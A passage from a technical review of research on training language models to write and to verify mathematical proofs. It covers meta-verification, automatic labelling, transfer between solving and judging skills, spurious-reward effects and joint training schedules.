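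The overconfidence that Shao and colleagues saw bears on whether judging and reasoning are one capability, because skill at solving did not by itself produce reliable self-assessment. In each round of training, they start the solver from the weights of the judge they have just trained. The solver presumably began with the ability to judge proofs, and either lost it while training on proofs or did not apply it to its own proofs.

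After training with the combined reward, the final model both wrote and judged the proofs in the contest experiments below. A single model can therefore do both at a high level, but this doesn't show that learning one skill taught it the other, because the training rewarded each.

A model can learn to write strong proofs without being rewarded for its self-analysis. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) largely copied the reward for one of NVIDIA's Nemotron models but gave the proof a weight of 1 and the self-analysis a weight of 0. Their system still reached the gold-medal threshold at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It used two models to judge each proof during the search, so the solver's opinion of its own proof mattered less.

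### Labelling new proofs without experts

As a solver improves, its errors become subtler, and the judge needs new examples to keep up. Shao and colleagues automated the labelling of these examples. The judge writes many independent critiques of each proof. Whenever a critique reports an error, several meta-verification runs vote on whether the error is real. If enough critiques with the lowest score given to a proof are confirmed, that score becomes the label. If no reported error is confirmed, the proof is labelled 1. Shao and colleagues discard the remaining proofs or pass them to experts.

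The procedure needs both repeated critiques and meta-verification. If one critique has a 10% chance of finding a subtle flaw, 64 independent critiques have a 99.9% chance of finding it at least once. But if each critique also has a 5% chance of inventing an error in a sound proof, 64 of them will produce at least one false alarm 96% of the time. Meta-verification removes these false alarms. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

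A majority vote among verdicts would not work here, because a flaw that only one critique in ten finds would almost always be outvoted. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, found that majority voting hardly improved judging, while rejecting a proof as soon as any check found a flaw steadily improved it. In their best version, the judge checks the whole proof first and then smaller and smaller parts. On 1,000 olympiad solutions, this raised the share of flawed proofs that GPT-5-mini rejected from about 66% to 82%, but lowered the share of sound proofs it accepted from 92% to 85%.

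When a judge rejects a proof that human graders accepted, the graders are sometimes the ones who are wrong. Huang, Tang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs that graders had given full marks but GPT-5 had rejected. In nine, GPT-5 had found a critical error that the graders had missed. In another nine the error was minor, and only two objections were nonsense. With the much smaller Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense, so weak judges need a check on their critiques far more than strong ones do.

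The procedure also assumes that confirming a reported error is easier than finding one. Nie and colleagues tested this with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on research-level mathematics. They measured how well it ranked correct items above incorrect ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged individual reported errors.

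Nie and colleagues' system has one stage that searches for errors and another that tries to confirm them. When its threshold was set to reject at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 58% of invalid ones, compared with 36% for repeated verdicts on the whole solution. Training the confirming stage raised the 58% to 62%. Nie and colleagues also ran the system with frontier models on 11 OpenAI preprints, each presenting a solution to a central problem in its field. It found nontrivial mistakes in all 11, and experts confirmed them, although the main conclusions held after correction.

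More critiques do not help if the judge cannot detect an error at all. The automatic procedure then labels the flawed proof as perfect, and the next judge trains on that label.

### What the experts graded

For the contests, Shao and colleagues let their final model search at length. It began with 64 proofs per problem and wrote 64 critiques of each. It then used these critiques to revise the highest-scoring proofs, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passed all 64 checks. Mathematical experts graded the best proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, it scored 118 out of 120, and the top human score was 90. Experts also graded its proofs on IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 olympiad-style problems.

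The model's own judge graded the rest. By its scores, the model outperformed GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems, and its proofs of IMO shortlist problems improved over up to seven revisions. These comparisons favour the model because it trained on the same judge's scores. The expert grades are much stronger evidence that the whole system works, but they do not show how much meta-verification or honest self-assessment contributed, because the experts did not grade a version without them.

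At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave Moshkov and colleagues' system 30 of 42 points. The system's own judges had put the total at about 32, and so did a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The whole difference came from two problems on which the official graders awarded one point each. The judges and the jury overrated the same proofs even though their models came from four different developers.

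The system's acceptance rule was strict, requiring a proof to get full marks in all 16 judgements. On 300 development proofs, this rule accepted 1.1% of those the jury considered wrong and rejected 81% of those the jury considered right. One proof that passed still relied on an invalid symmetry argument, and a counterexample refuted its result. All 24 judgements from three versions of the model had given that proof full marks.

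### Learning from a judge that has seen the solution

Meta-verification needs experts to grade critiques. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) uses reference solutions instead. A model that cannot find the flaw in an attempt on its own often can when it is also given a correct solution, because it only has to compare the two.

They turn this into a training signal by using the same model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees the problem x, the attempt y and the reference solution y*. The student sees only x and y. Training moves the student's probabilities for verdicts and critiques towards the teacher's by minimising

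L_teach = E[ D( V(·|x, y), V*(·|x, y, y*) ) ]

Here V is the student, V* is the teacher and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the same distance that Yu and colleagues used to measure whether a model relies on its chain. The full loss adds the familiar reward for right verdicts, with a weight λ:

L = L_teach + λ · L_verdict

During training, the student writes the critiques, and the teacher's probabilities show how a better-informed judge would continue them. After training, the student judges without a reference.

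In one example, a sequence starts with the numbers 1 to 2020, and every later term is the average of the 2020 terms before it. The solver assumed that the limit was the plain average of the starting numbers and answered 1010, but the correct limit is 1347. The untrained judge accepted the solver's answer, while the trained judge rejected it and identified the assumption as the mistake.

Wu and Raghunathan used Qwen3-8B as both solver and judge on two sets of mathematics problems. The model had never solved the "Hardest" problems in 32 attempts and had solved the "Hard" ones less than 20% of the time. In each run, the judge criticised a solution and the solver revised it, for up to 20 rounds or until the judge accepted. With the trained judge, the solver answered 27.4% of the Hard problems correctly, compared with 20.6% with the untrained one. It answered 5.5% of the Hardest problems correctly,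 while Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, answered 2.7% correctly without a judge.

The alternatives did worse. Training the judge on verdicts alone helped only slightly. Imitating the teacher's critiques did not help at all, which Wu and Raghunathan attribute to the student drifting from the teacher's wording when it writes its own. They also tried rewarding critiques that GPT-5.2 approved, as a proxy for DeepSeek's second judge, but this had little effect. This isn't a fair test of meta-verification, because GPT-5.2 had not trained on expert-graded critiques, and the problems had final answers instead of requiring proofs.

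To separate the value of the critique from that of the verdict, Wu and Raghunathan also gave the solver true verdicts throughout and varied only the text that came with them. On the Hard problems, critiques from the untrained judge raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare notice that the solution appeared to be wrong. Critiques from the trained judge added another 3.2 points. Training therefore made the critiques themselves more useful to the solver.

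A critique can be useful without being true, and some of the trained judge's critiques are still false. In a problem about a watch that loses time, the judge correctly rejects the solution but objects to its elapsed time of 140 hours, then calculates the same figure itself. Other critiques contain little more than the claim that a different approach is correct. The training method may cause this. The teacher can tell from the reference that an attempt is wrong, and a student that imitates the teacher may learn to sound equally sure without being able to find the mistake. Having experts grade the critiques would show how often this happens.

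### Training the solver with critiques

Wu and Raghunathan then froze the trained judge and used it to train a solver that had stopped improving under RLVR. The solver writes an attempt, reads the judge's critique and revises, and an outcome check rewards the final answer. The solver's pass@1 on the first attempt, before any critique, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the Hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the Hard ones. The same amount of additional RLVR brought no gain. This is surprising because the reward depends on the revised answer, so the solver could have relied on the judge to catch its errors.

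The natural explanation is that accurate critiques taught the solver to avoid its mistakes. A comparison with other ways of continuing the training casts doubt on this. The figures are averages over both sets of problems:

| Further training | First attempt | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| In the loop, with the solver's own untrained critiques | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| With the first half of the reference solution as a hint | 29.1% | 38.5% |
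| In the loop, with the trained judge | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The solver had not been trained to judge, but its own critiques produced 6.1 of the 7.5 points gained on the first attempt. Accurate critiques mattered more after 20 rounds, when the trained judge's advantage was about four points.

Much of the first-attempt gain may come from practice at revising. Revision also makes right answers more common, which alone would help under GRPO because fewer groups would have no right answer. If revision raises accuracy on a problem from 5% to 15%, the share of groups of eight without a right answer falls from 66% to 27%. A training run in which every critique read "try again" would show how much the content of the critiques matters. Without that run, the experiment is good evidence that working with critiques improves a solver, but weak evidence that better judging does.

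### How a judge can strengthen a weak solver

A judge can also improve results without changing the solver. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) proves this for judges that check one step at a time. The paper calls a solver α-good on a problem if, after every correct partial chain it writes, its next step is correct with probability at least α. Such a solver may still rarely succeed on its own. With α = 0.5 and ten steps, the probability of a fully correct chain can be as low as 0.5^10, or one in 1,024.

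If a judge checks each step, the solver can try again until the judge accepts. With a perfect judge and up to 12 tries per step, the chance of getting stuck at any one step is 0.5^12, or one in 4,096, and the solver completes a correct chain 99.8% of the time.

A learned judge makes mistakes, and the theory keeps two kinds apart. It makes a soundness mistake when it accepts a wrong step and a completeness mistake when it rejects a right one. The combined system returns either a chain or "I don't know", with

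P(wrong chain) ≤ ε_s

P("I don't know") ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ

where γ is the share of problems on which the solver is α-good. The terms ε_s and ε_c depend on how many soundness and completeness mistakes the judge can make while it learns, and δ is a small probability that the training fails. Only soundness mistakes can lead to wrong chains. Completeness mistakes make the system give up more often.

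This suggests training a judge that never accepts a wrong step, but such a judge can be very slow to learn. Suppose the right judge is one of 1,024 candidates. A learner that is allowed both kinds of mistake can find it after at most ten mistakes. A learner that must never accept a wrong step may reject correct steps 1,023 times before finding it. In the example that proves this, letting the learner accept a wrong step once reduces the total number of mistakes to one.

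Balcan and colleagues also show why a judge should train on the chains that its own decisions lead to. A perfect judge never rejects a good step, so records of its decisions can't show what a solver writes after such a mistake. They construct a case in which the solver responds to a wrongly rejected step by starting to propose a hidden wrong step that almost never appears in those records. Similarly, Wu and Raghunathan found that a judge learned from critiques it wrote itself but not from the teacher's. Both papers also describe the same way to do without a human expert. If each problem has only a few correct chains and all of them are known, a partial chain is correct exactly when it begins one of them.

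The theorem assumes that some candidate judge is perfect, that every correct partial chain can lead to a full solution, and that a judge can assess each step from the problem and the steps before it. The last assumption may be hard to meet for long proofs, because a proof that omits a case can still have only valid steps. Kong and colleagues analysed the invalid proofs that GPT-5.5 had accepted and found that 66% of the errors it missed were faulty inferences and 22% were structural, such as an incomplete argument.

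## If only one of the two skills is trained, does the other improve?

Wu and Raghunathan's solver improved almost as much with its own untrained critiques as with a trained judge, so better judging may have contributed little to the gain. The transfer test gives clearer evidence because it trains a model on only one skill.

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) tested both directions. They trained two copies each of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of mathematics problems with known answers. One copy was trained to solve the problems, with eight attempts at each and the outcome check as the reward. The other copy also made eight attempts at each problem, but only to supply answers for it to judge. It was rewarded only for its verdicts on a balanced mix of its own right and wrong answers.

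### From solving to judging

The models then judged solutions by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their accuracy was:

| Model size | Untrained | Trained on solving | Trained on judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.58% | 45.95% (+0.37) | 62.31% (+16.73) |
| 3 billion | 59.82% | 55.19% (−4.63) | 65.69% (+5.87) |
| 7 billion | 64.46% | 68.84% (+4.38) | 69.50% (+5.04) |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve does not improve judging, and the average change in judging across their three model sizes was almost exactly zero. But in the largest model, training on solving improved judging nearly as much as training on judging did. The lack of transfer may therefore occur only in smaller models, although one result per size is too little to establish a trend.

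The smallest model's 17-point gain from judging practice is also less impressive than it looks. Before training, the model was right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing. Some of the gain may come from correcting a bias towards one verdict or from learning to give verdicts in the expected form.

### From judging to solving

In the other direction, the result is more surprising. The judging run never rewarded a correct solution, but its models solved about as many problems as those trained on solving. These are averages over six sets of mathematics problems, with 16 attempts at each problem:

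| Model size | Accuracy, trained on solving | Accuracy, trained on judging | Tokens, trained on solving | Tokens, trained on judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on judging needed about a quarter as many tokens per solution as the model trained on solving. Chen and colleagues think it detects when its work is likely to be wrong and so does less unnecessary rechecking. However, the solving model's reasoning chains may have grown longer during training, which could explain part of the difference.

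Training on solving gave better results on the 2025 AIME, which the averages don't show. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 18.1% after training on solving and 11.7% after training on judging. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 16.3% after training on solving and 19.4% after training on judging. The 2025 problems are the better test of reasoning because the models can't have memorised them. The 2025 gap is only about two of the 30 problems, but the 3-billion-parameter model showed a smaller gap in the same direction. Long chains of reasoning may be worth the extra tokens on hard, unfamiliar problems. On the 2025 problems, the larger model wrote 6,397 tokens per solution after training on solving and 1,369 after training on judging.

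### What the untrained models could already do

If a model trained on judging matches one trained on solving, the result is impressive only when training on solving helped. Chen and colleagues' main comparison leaves out the untrained models. They report an untrained model's score only in a separate experiment, which used the smallest model and took a majority vote over 32 attempts. Averaged over four problem sets, the untrained model scored 23.1%, the one trained on solving 23.4% and the one trained on judging 25.1%. Voting cancels out many random errors, so the gains on single attempts could be larger. Even so, a thousand steps of training on solving seem to have improved the model very little, and training on judging only slightly more.

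Training signal may also have been easier to obtain in the judging run. Before choosing answers to judge, Chen and colleagues discarded problems on which every attempt was wrong, and they describe this filter only for the judging run. Such problems provide no signal in ordinary GRPO, and a small model will fail every attempt on many competition problems.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides indirect evidence that training the 7-billion-parameter model to solve problems may have improved it little. Shao, Li and colleagues trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with known answers as the reward and saw minimal improvement within 100 steps. They suspect that its developers' own reinforcement learning had already achieved most of the possible gains. Chen and colleagues trained ten times as long on different problems, so their solving run may have done better. If it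 did not, the two trained models scored alike mainly because training had changed neither one much.

Missing or faulty baselines are common in this field. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below the official or standardised ones. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when tested properly. Common causes included an unsuitable prompt and a program that failed to find the answer in the model's text.

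### Rewards that contain no information

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, is better known for a finding that affects any claim about why training worked. Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose by:

| Reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
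| Right answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Coin flips | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The starting score may be too low, for the reasons Chandak and colleagues give. But random rewards cannot teach a model mathematics, so most of the improvement must have come from abilities it already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, without being able to run it, and these solutions were right much more often than the rest. During training with random rewards, the share with code rose above 90%. Making the model start with a sentence saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

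Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO's clipping rule. When rewards are coin flips, the average advantage of every token is zero, so increases and decreases in its probability should cancel out. But with a 20% clipping limit, if a token starts at a probability of 0.90, clipping stops decreases at 0.72 and would stop increases only above 1.08, which a probability can't reach. Behaviors that are already common can therefore become more common. When the researchers removed the clipping, accuracy rose or fell by chance from run to run.

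This explanation is disputed. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, gives two others. One is memorisation. Given the first 60% of a problem from MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The other is that strong models improve under almost any reward. The arguments for this are that the clipping effect is too small to matter and that some models outside the Qwen family also improve.

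The content of the prompts may matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on strings of random tokens. The outcome differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Judging prompts contain a lot of mathematics, so training on them might improve a model's problem solving even if the model learned nothing from the verdicts.

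Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore needs a control run that rewards verdicts at random, with the same judging prompts and number of steps.

I expect their result to hold up under this control at 7 billion parameters, because random rewards barely changed Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's performance in Shao, Li and colleagues' tests. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) likewise found only marginal gains in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But if random rewards have little effect because a model has little left to gain, that model is also poorly suited to showing that judging improves solving.

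### Judging by solving again

Even if the control shows that accurate verdicts matter, the model may not have learned anything from judging that it wouldn't learn from solving. If it judges by solving the problem again and comparing answers, training it to judge is another way of training it to solve.

Chen and colleagues describe the judge's input as a problem and an answer. If the answer did not include the reasoning behind it, the obvious way for the judge to reach a verdict was to solve the problem again.

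Let q be the probability that the judge solves the problem correctly, and m the probability that a wrong attempt reproduces the wrong answer it was given. The judge accepts a right answer with probability q. It rejects a wrong one unless it makes the same mistake. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, its expected reward is

½q + ½[1 − (1 − q)m]

Each percentage point of solving accuracy adds at least half a point to the reward for correct verdicts, so reinforcement learning on verdicts pushes the model to solve problems more accurately. The signal is noisy, though. If the proposed answer is incorrectly 24, a judge that wrongly gets 3 still rejects it and receives the full reward.

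If shared mistakes are rare enough to ignore, a judge that only solves the problem and compares answers is right (1 + q)/2 of the time, where q is its average solving score. For the models trained on judging, this formula predicts judging accuracies of 61%, 65% and 69%, close to the measured 62%, 66% and 69.5%. For the models trained on solving, it predicts 60%, 64% and 69%, but the measured accuracies were 46%, 55% and 69%.

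So the two smaller models may have been able to solve the problems but not used that ability when judging solutions. Training on judging would have taught them to use it, while the largest model may have been using it already. The close match could be a coincidence. The formula assumes that half of the solutions in the judging test were right and that its problems were as hard on average as those in the solving test. Reading the judges' chains of thought would be a much better way to learn how often they solve the problem again.

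### Judging without a written chain

A model that has to give its verdict immediately can't solve the problem again in writing. *VeriThinker* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) trained models to give immediate verdicts, though its aim was to shorten their chains of thought. The model read a problem and a full solution and learned to respond with one of two fixed sentences, either approving the solution or saying it might contain mistakes. The paper used supervised training, not reinforcement learning, and never trained the model on solving problems.

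DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's average solution to a MATH-500 problem shrank from 3,790 to 2,125 tokens, while its accuracy rose from 94.0% to 94.8%. On the 2025 AIME, its solutions shrank from 14,321 to 10,287 tokens and its accuracy rose from 38.7% to 40.8%, a gain of less than one problem. Two other models, one with 14 billion parameters and a Llama-based one with 8 billion, also wrote shorter solutions with similar accuracy.

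The training clearly changed how these models solve problems, but there is little sign that it helped them solve more of them. This fits the idea that gains in accuracy come from practice at solving, but the evidence is weak because the models were already strong and a different kind of training might have had different effects.

Chen, Ma and colleagues also ran controls that the reinforcement learning experiment lacks. When they assigned the two responses at random, the chains did not get shorter. When they swapped the responses, so that the model approved wrong solutions and rejected right ones, the chains shortened as much as before and accuracy held up. Replacing the responses with "North" and "South" worked too. The model seems to have learned to tell two groups of solutions apart, whatever words it used for them.

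The trained model then used this distinction while solving problems. Chen, Ma and colleagues took correct chains for 50 problems and cut each one just before the model first wrote "Wait", which is how it tends to start rechecking. The trained model was much less likely than the original to continue with "Wait". When they planted an arithmetic error in the chain, such as 3 × 7 = 27, the trained model was as likely as the original to write "Wait", or slightly more likely. A model that had learned to imitate short chains wrote "Wait" less often in both cases.

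Chen and colleagues tested this ability on 1,545 problems. They took reasoning chains from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the opening steps to include mistakes. Each model they tested received the problem and the flawed opening and had to continue from there. For Beth's cookies, the opening might convert 8 dozen into 80 cookies, and a model would have to notice the mistake to reach the correct answer, 6. The model trained on judging reached the right answer much more often than the untrained model or the model trained on solving. The model trained on solving did only marginally better than the untrained one.

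This is the best evidence in the paper that judging teaches something that solving does not. The test includes the untrained model and distinguishes between two models that score about the same on ordinary problems. But a model could also succeed by ignoring the opening and starting over, as a judge does when it solves a problem again. Repeating the test with undamaged openings would help check for this. A model that catches errors should continue from sound steps and recheck only the faulty ones, as Chen, Ma and colleagues' models did.

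### Learning from a stronger model's critiques

Much larger gains in solving come from *Critique Fine-Tuning*, in which Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to imitate critiques. They took 50,000 questions with unreliable answers from educational websites and had GPT-4o criticise each answer. The models learned to write the critique when given the question and the answer. On six mathematics sets, their average accuracy at solving was:

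| Starting model | Untrained | Best result from imitating solutions | Trained on critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The last row shows the most impressive gain, but it is the least informative. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained about 25 points on the MATH problems from the critiques, but it also gained 21 points on MATH-500 when it was rewarded at random. The average gain of seven points for DeepSeek-Math-7B is more convincing because that model is not a Qwen model.

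A critique by GPT-4o can also contain much of the solution. A critique explaining why 48 / 16 = 3 is the wrong answer for Beth's guests would probably include a correct count of the cookies, and a model trained to imitate the critique also learns that calculation. With critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached only 52.0%, so some of the gain depends on the strength of the teacher model.

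The teacher's knowledge can't explain all of the gain from training on critiques, because imitating GPT-4o's own solutions to the same questions worked less well for all three models. Seeing a wrong solution beside its correction may be more instructive than seeing a correct solution alone. That is a good reason to train on critiques, but it doesn't show whether training only judging improves solving, since the models practised both in the same text.

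### The same asymmetry with images

The closest parallel to Chen and colleagues' experiment is *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, in which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on 40,000 comparisons. In each comparison, the model saw an image, a question and two responses, and was rewarded mainly for choosing the response that human or GPT-based annotators had preferred. A small part of the reward was for following a set format in which it reasoned before answering.

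Two controls make this study especially useful. One is the untrained model with the same instruction to reason first, and the other is a model trained on the format reward alone. The table also includes ThinkLite-VL-7B, which has the same starting model but trained only on solving:

| Average score | Untrained | Format reward only | Trained on judging | Trained on solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image reasoning | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 46.9 |
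| Video reasoning | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Perception and general questions | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| Judging | 62.0 | 62.6 | 68.1 | 57.2 |

Training a model to judge improved its solving about as much as training it to solve did, but training it to solve made its judging worse. Three other models trained to solve from the same starting model also judged worse than that model did. Chen and colleagues later reported the same pattern, and in this study the untrained model's scores show that the improvement in solving is real, though modest.

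Wang, Li and colleagues repeated the judging half of the experiment with MiMo-VL and Llama-3.2-Vision, and both skills improved again. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of the Qwen family. These tests don't show whether it holds for large models, and Chen and colleagues name larger models and other domains as open questions.

The format reward is a weaker control than a random reward would be. Once all of a model's responses have the right format, every advantage is zero and training stops, so this control can't show the effect of continued updates that carry no useful information. Random preferences would test that.

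Wang, Li and colleagues credit the gains partly to better perception. The model has to look closely at an image both to decide which of two descriptions fits it and to answer questions about it. This resembles judging a solution by solving the problem again, except that the model looks instead of calculating. Part of the benefit may also come from the annotators' preferences, which gave the model information about which description was more accurate, whereas Chen and colleagues' models received only the outcome check's labels.

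### What one-way transfer would mean

These results suggest that solving and judging are distinct but related skills. Training on solving made the 3-billion-parameter model and the image models worse at judging, which counts against a single skill, since training on either task would then improve both. The two are probably not entirely separate either, because training on judging improved solving in the image models.

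The results are easier to explain if judging an answer usually includes solving the problem. Practice at judging would then also be practice at solving, but not the reverse. Training on solving may make a model less likely to reject an answer, since that training never requires it to call one wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model may have improved as a judge because it was already good at comparing answers.

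On this account, the skill that transfers is solving, so the transfer is weaker evidence about judgement than it seems. Researchers could test this by training models to judge answers they can check without solving the problem, such as completed sudoku grids. If models trained only to check grids became better at filling them in, and models rewarded at random did not, then learning to judge would itself have improved reasoning.

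## Does training one model on both skills improve each?

Few developers would train a model on judging alone, because the same answer key can provide rewards for both its verdicts and its solutions. To train both skills, developers can use both rewards in the same update, alternate between the skills, or train one first, as Shao and colleagues did when they started DeepSeekMath-V2's solver from the weights of its judge. Most of these methods improve judging considerably. The gains in solving are smaller, and it is unclear how much of them comes from better judging.

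### Both skills in the same update

In Liu and colleagues' method, the policy writes eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems. It then critiques 128 of these solutions eight times each, and earns the judging reward each time its mark matches the outcome check's. A single round of PPO then trains the policy on all 8,192 solutions and 1,024 critiques. Because the policy has just written the solutions, it practises judging on the errors it currently makes.

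They trained Qwen2.5 base models on competition mathematics with and without the critiques. These are averages over five problem sets, with each model judging its own solutions:

| Model size | Solving, trained on solving | Solving, trained on both | Judging, trained on solving | Judging, trained on both | Judging, if it rejected everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 24.0% | 24.4% | 26.8% | 74.5% | 75.6% |
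| 3 billion | 32.5% | 33.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| 7 billion | 41.7% | 42.9% | 46.6% | 69.2% | 57.1% |

The last column shows the score that the model trained on both skills would get if it called all its solutions wrong, assuming that it always put its answer in the required box.

The smallest model's judging score rose from 26.8% to 74.5%, but the starting score is suspiciously low. The judge chooses among three marks, so random guessing would give about 33%. Malformed verdicts could explain a score below that, and Liu and colleagues do not report how common they were, but such verdicts would also lower the judge's score on right solutions. On MATH, the model solved 55.3% of the problems and scored 54.1% as a judge, almost exactly what it would get by approving everything. The other sets show a similar pattern, so most of the low score probably comes from approving wrong solutions.

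Training on both skills corrected this bias, but at 1.5 billion parameters the model's average judging accuracy is no better than if it had rejected every solution. The model learned to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones on MATH, where it judged 75.9% correctly and accepting or rejecting everything would score about 50%. On the AIME, it judged 85% correctly, while rejecting everything would have scored 97%. The two larger models beat rejecting everything by 8 and 12 points, which is better evidence of judging skill than the headline figure.

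Solving improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. In the two larger models, nearly all the improvement came from AMC 2023, a set of 40 problems, where a gain of about five points is two more problems solved. The 7-billion-parameter model did not improve by more than half a point on any other set.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that training on both skills makes models check their work more effectively while solving. They looked at solutions containing words such as "verify" or "recheck". For the 7-billion-parameter model, an average of 33.2% of these solutions were correct after training on both skills, compared with 26.7% after training on solving alone. But this difference also comes almost entirely from AMC, where the percentages correspond to 10 correct solutions out of 26 and 2 out of 23, respectively.

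The trained judge is more useful for choosing among finished answers. With four attempts per problem, weighting votes by the model's scores of its own answers beat plain majority voting by 0.2 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. For the larger model, this gain is bigger than the single-attempt gain from training on both skills.

### Keeping the judging data current and difficult

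Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, also train both skills together, but take the solutions to judge from a buffer of those the policy wrote in the last 60 training steps. Each batch mixes new problems with solutions from the buffer. The researchers discard older solutions because these contain errors the policy no longer makes. A 20-step buffer made judging less stable, and much longer buffers lowered judging accuracy late in training.

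Their judging reward also adjusts for difficulty. If a share p of the policy's solutions to a problem is right, the judge earns

2(1 − p) for accepting a right solution

2p for rejecting a wrong one

and nothing for a mistaken verdict. If six of eight solutions are right, accepting a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. The judge therefore earns most for noticing a rare error on an easy problem or a rare success on a hard one.

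This reward removes the incentive to approve everything. A judge that accepts every solution earns 2p(1 − p) on average, the same as one that rejects every solution. If the judge thinks a solution has probability q of being right, accepting it has the higher expected reward only when q is greater than p, meaning that the solution is more likely to be right than the policy's usual attempt at that problem. This is close to the comparison GRPO makes within a group. Recognising that a problem is hard is therefore not enough to earn the reward.

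Zhang and colleagues compared this method with ordinary GRPO, which trains only solving, in two models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 43.8% accuracy on five mathematics sets after training on both skills and 43.0% after training on solving alone. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B averaged 56.6% and 52.9%, and this 3.7-point gain is the largest from joint training in mathematics among these studies. The smaller model scored 87.0% on MATH-500 with either kind of training, but joint training raised its scores by about five points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on AMC. It writes much longer chains than the larger model, with up to 14,336 tokens available, so it may have more opportunity to use a checking skill while solving.

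The judging results are harder to interpret. The 7-billion-parameter model judged 87.2% of its own MATH-500 solutions correctly, compared with 73.2% for the untrained model. But the trained model solves 83.6% of these problems, so it would score about 84% by approving every solution. The smaller model judged 56.7% of its AIME solutions correctly, and it would have scored roughly 57% by rejecting them all. Zhang and colleagues compare their judges with untrained and commercial models but not with the models trained only on solving, so these figures do not show how much of the improvement required judging practice.

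Even so, the verdicts helped the model choose among 16 attempts. Adding them to a majority vote raised average accuracy by 0.8 points for the larger model and 3.4 points for the smaller one. Generating the verdicts takes extra computation, but each used only 24% as many tokens as a solution in the larger model and 35% in the smaller one.

Zhang and colleagues speculate that judging gives the model a deeper understanding of a problem's logical structure, which helps it solve the problem. They measured only how the buffer and the adjusted reward affected judging. Measuring solving in the same runs would have shown whether it improves when judging does.

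### Taking turns

Chen and colleagues compared three schedules. In the mixed one, every update contains both skills, as in the two methods above. In the judging-first one, the model spends 400 steps on judging and then 600 on solving. In the alternating one, a phase of judging follows every few steps of solving and uses the solutions from those steps. All runs lasted 1,000 steps. Average solving accuracy on six mathematics sets was:

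| Model size | Solving only | Mixed | Judging first | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating was the best schedule at every model size, and mixing was the worst. At 7 billion parameters, mixing did worse than training without judging. Most of that loss came from the 2025 AIME, where accuracy fell from 18.1% to 9.8%, and AMC, where it fell from 65.3% to 59.2%, but the mixed model improved on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

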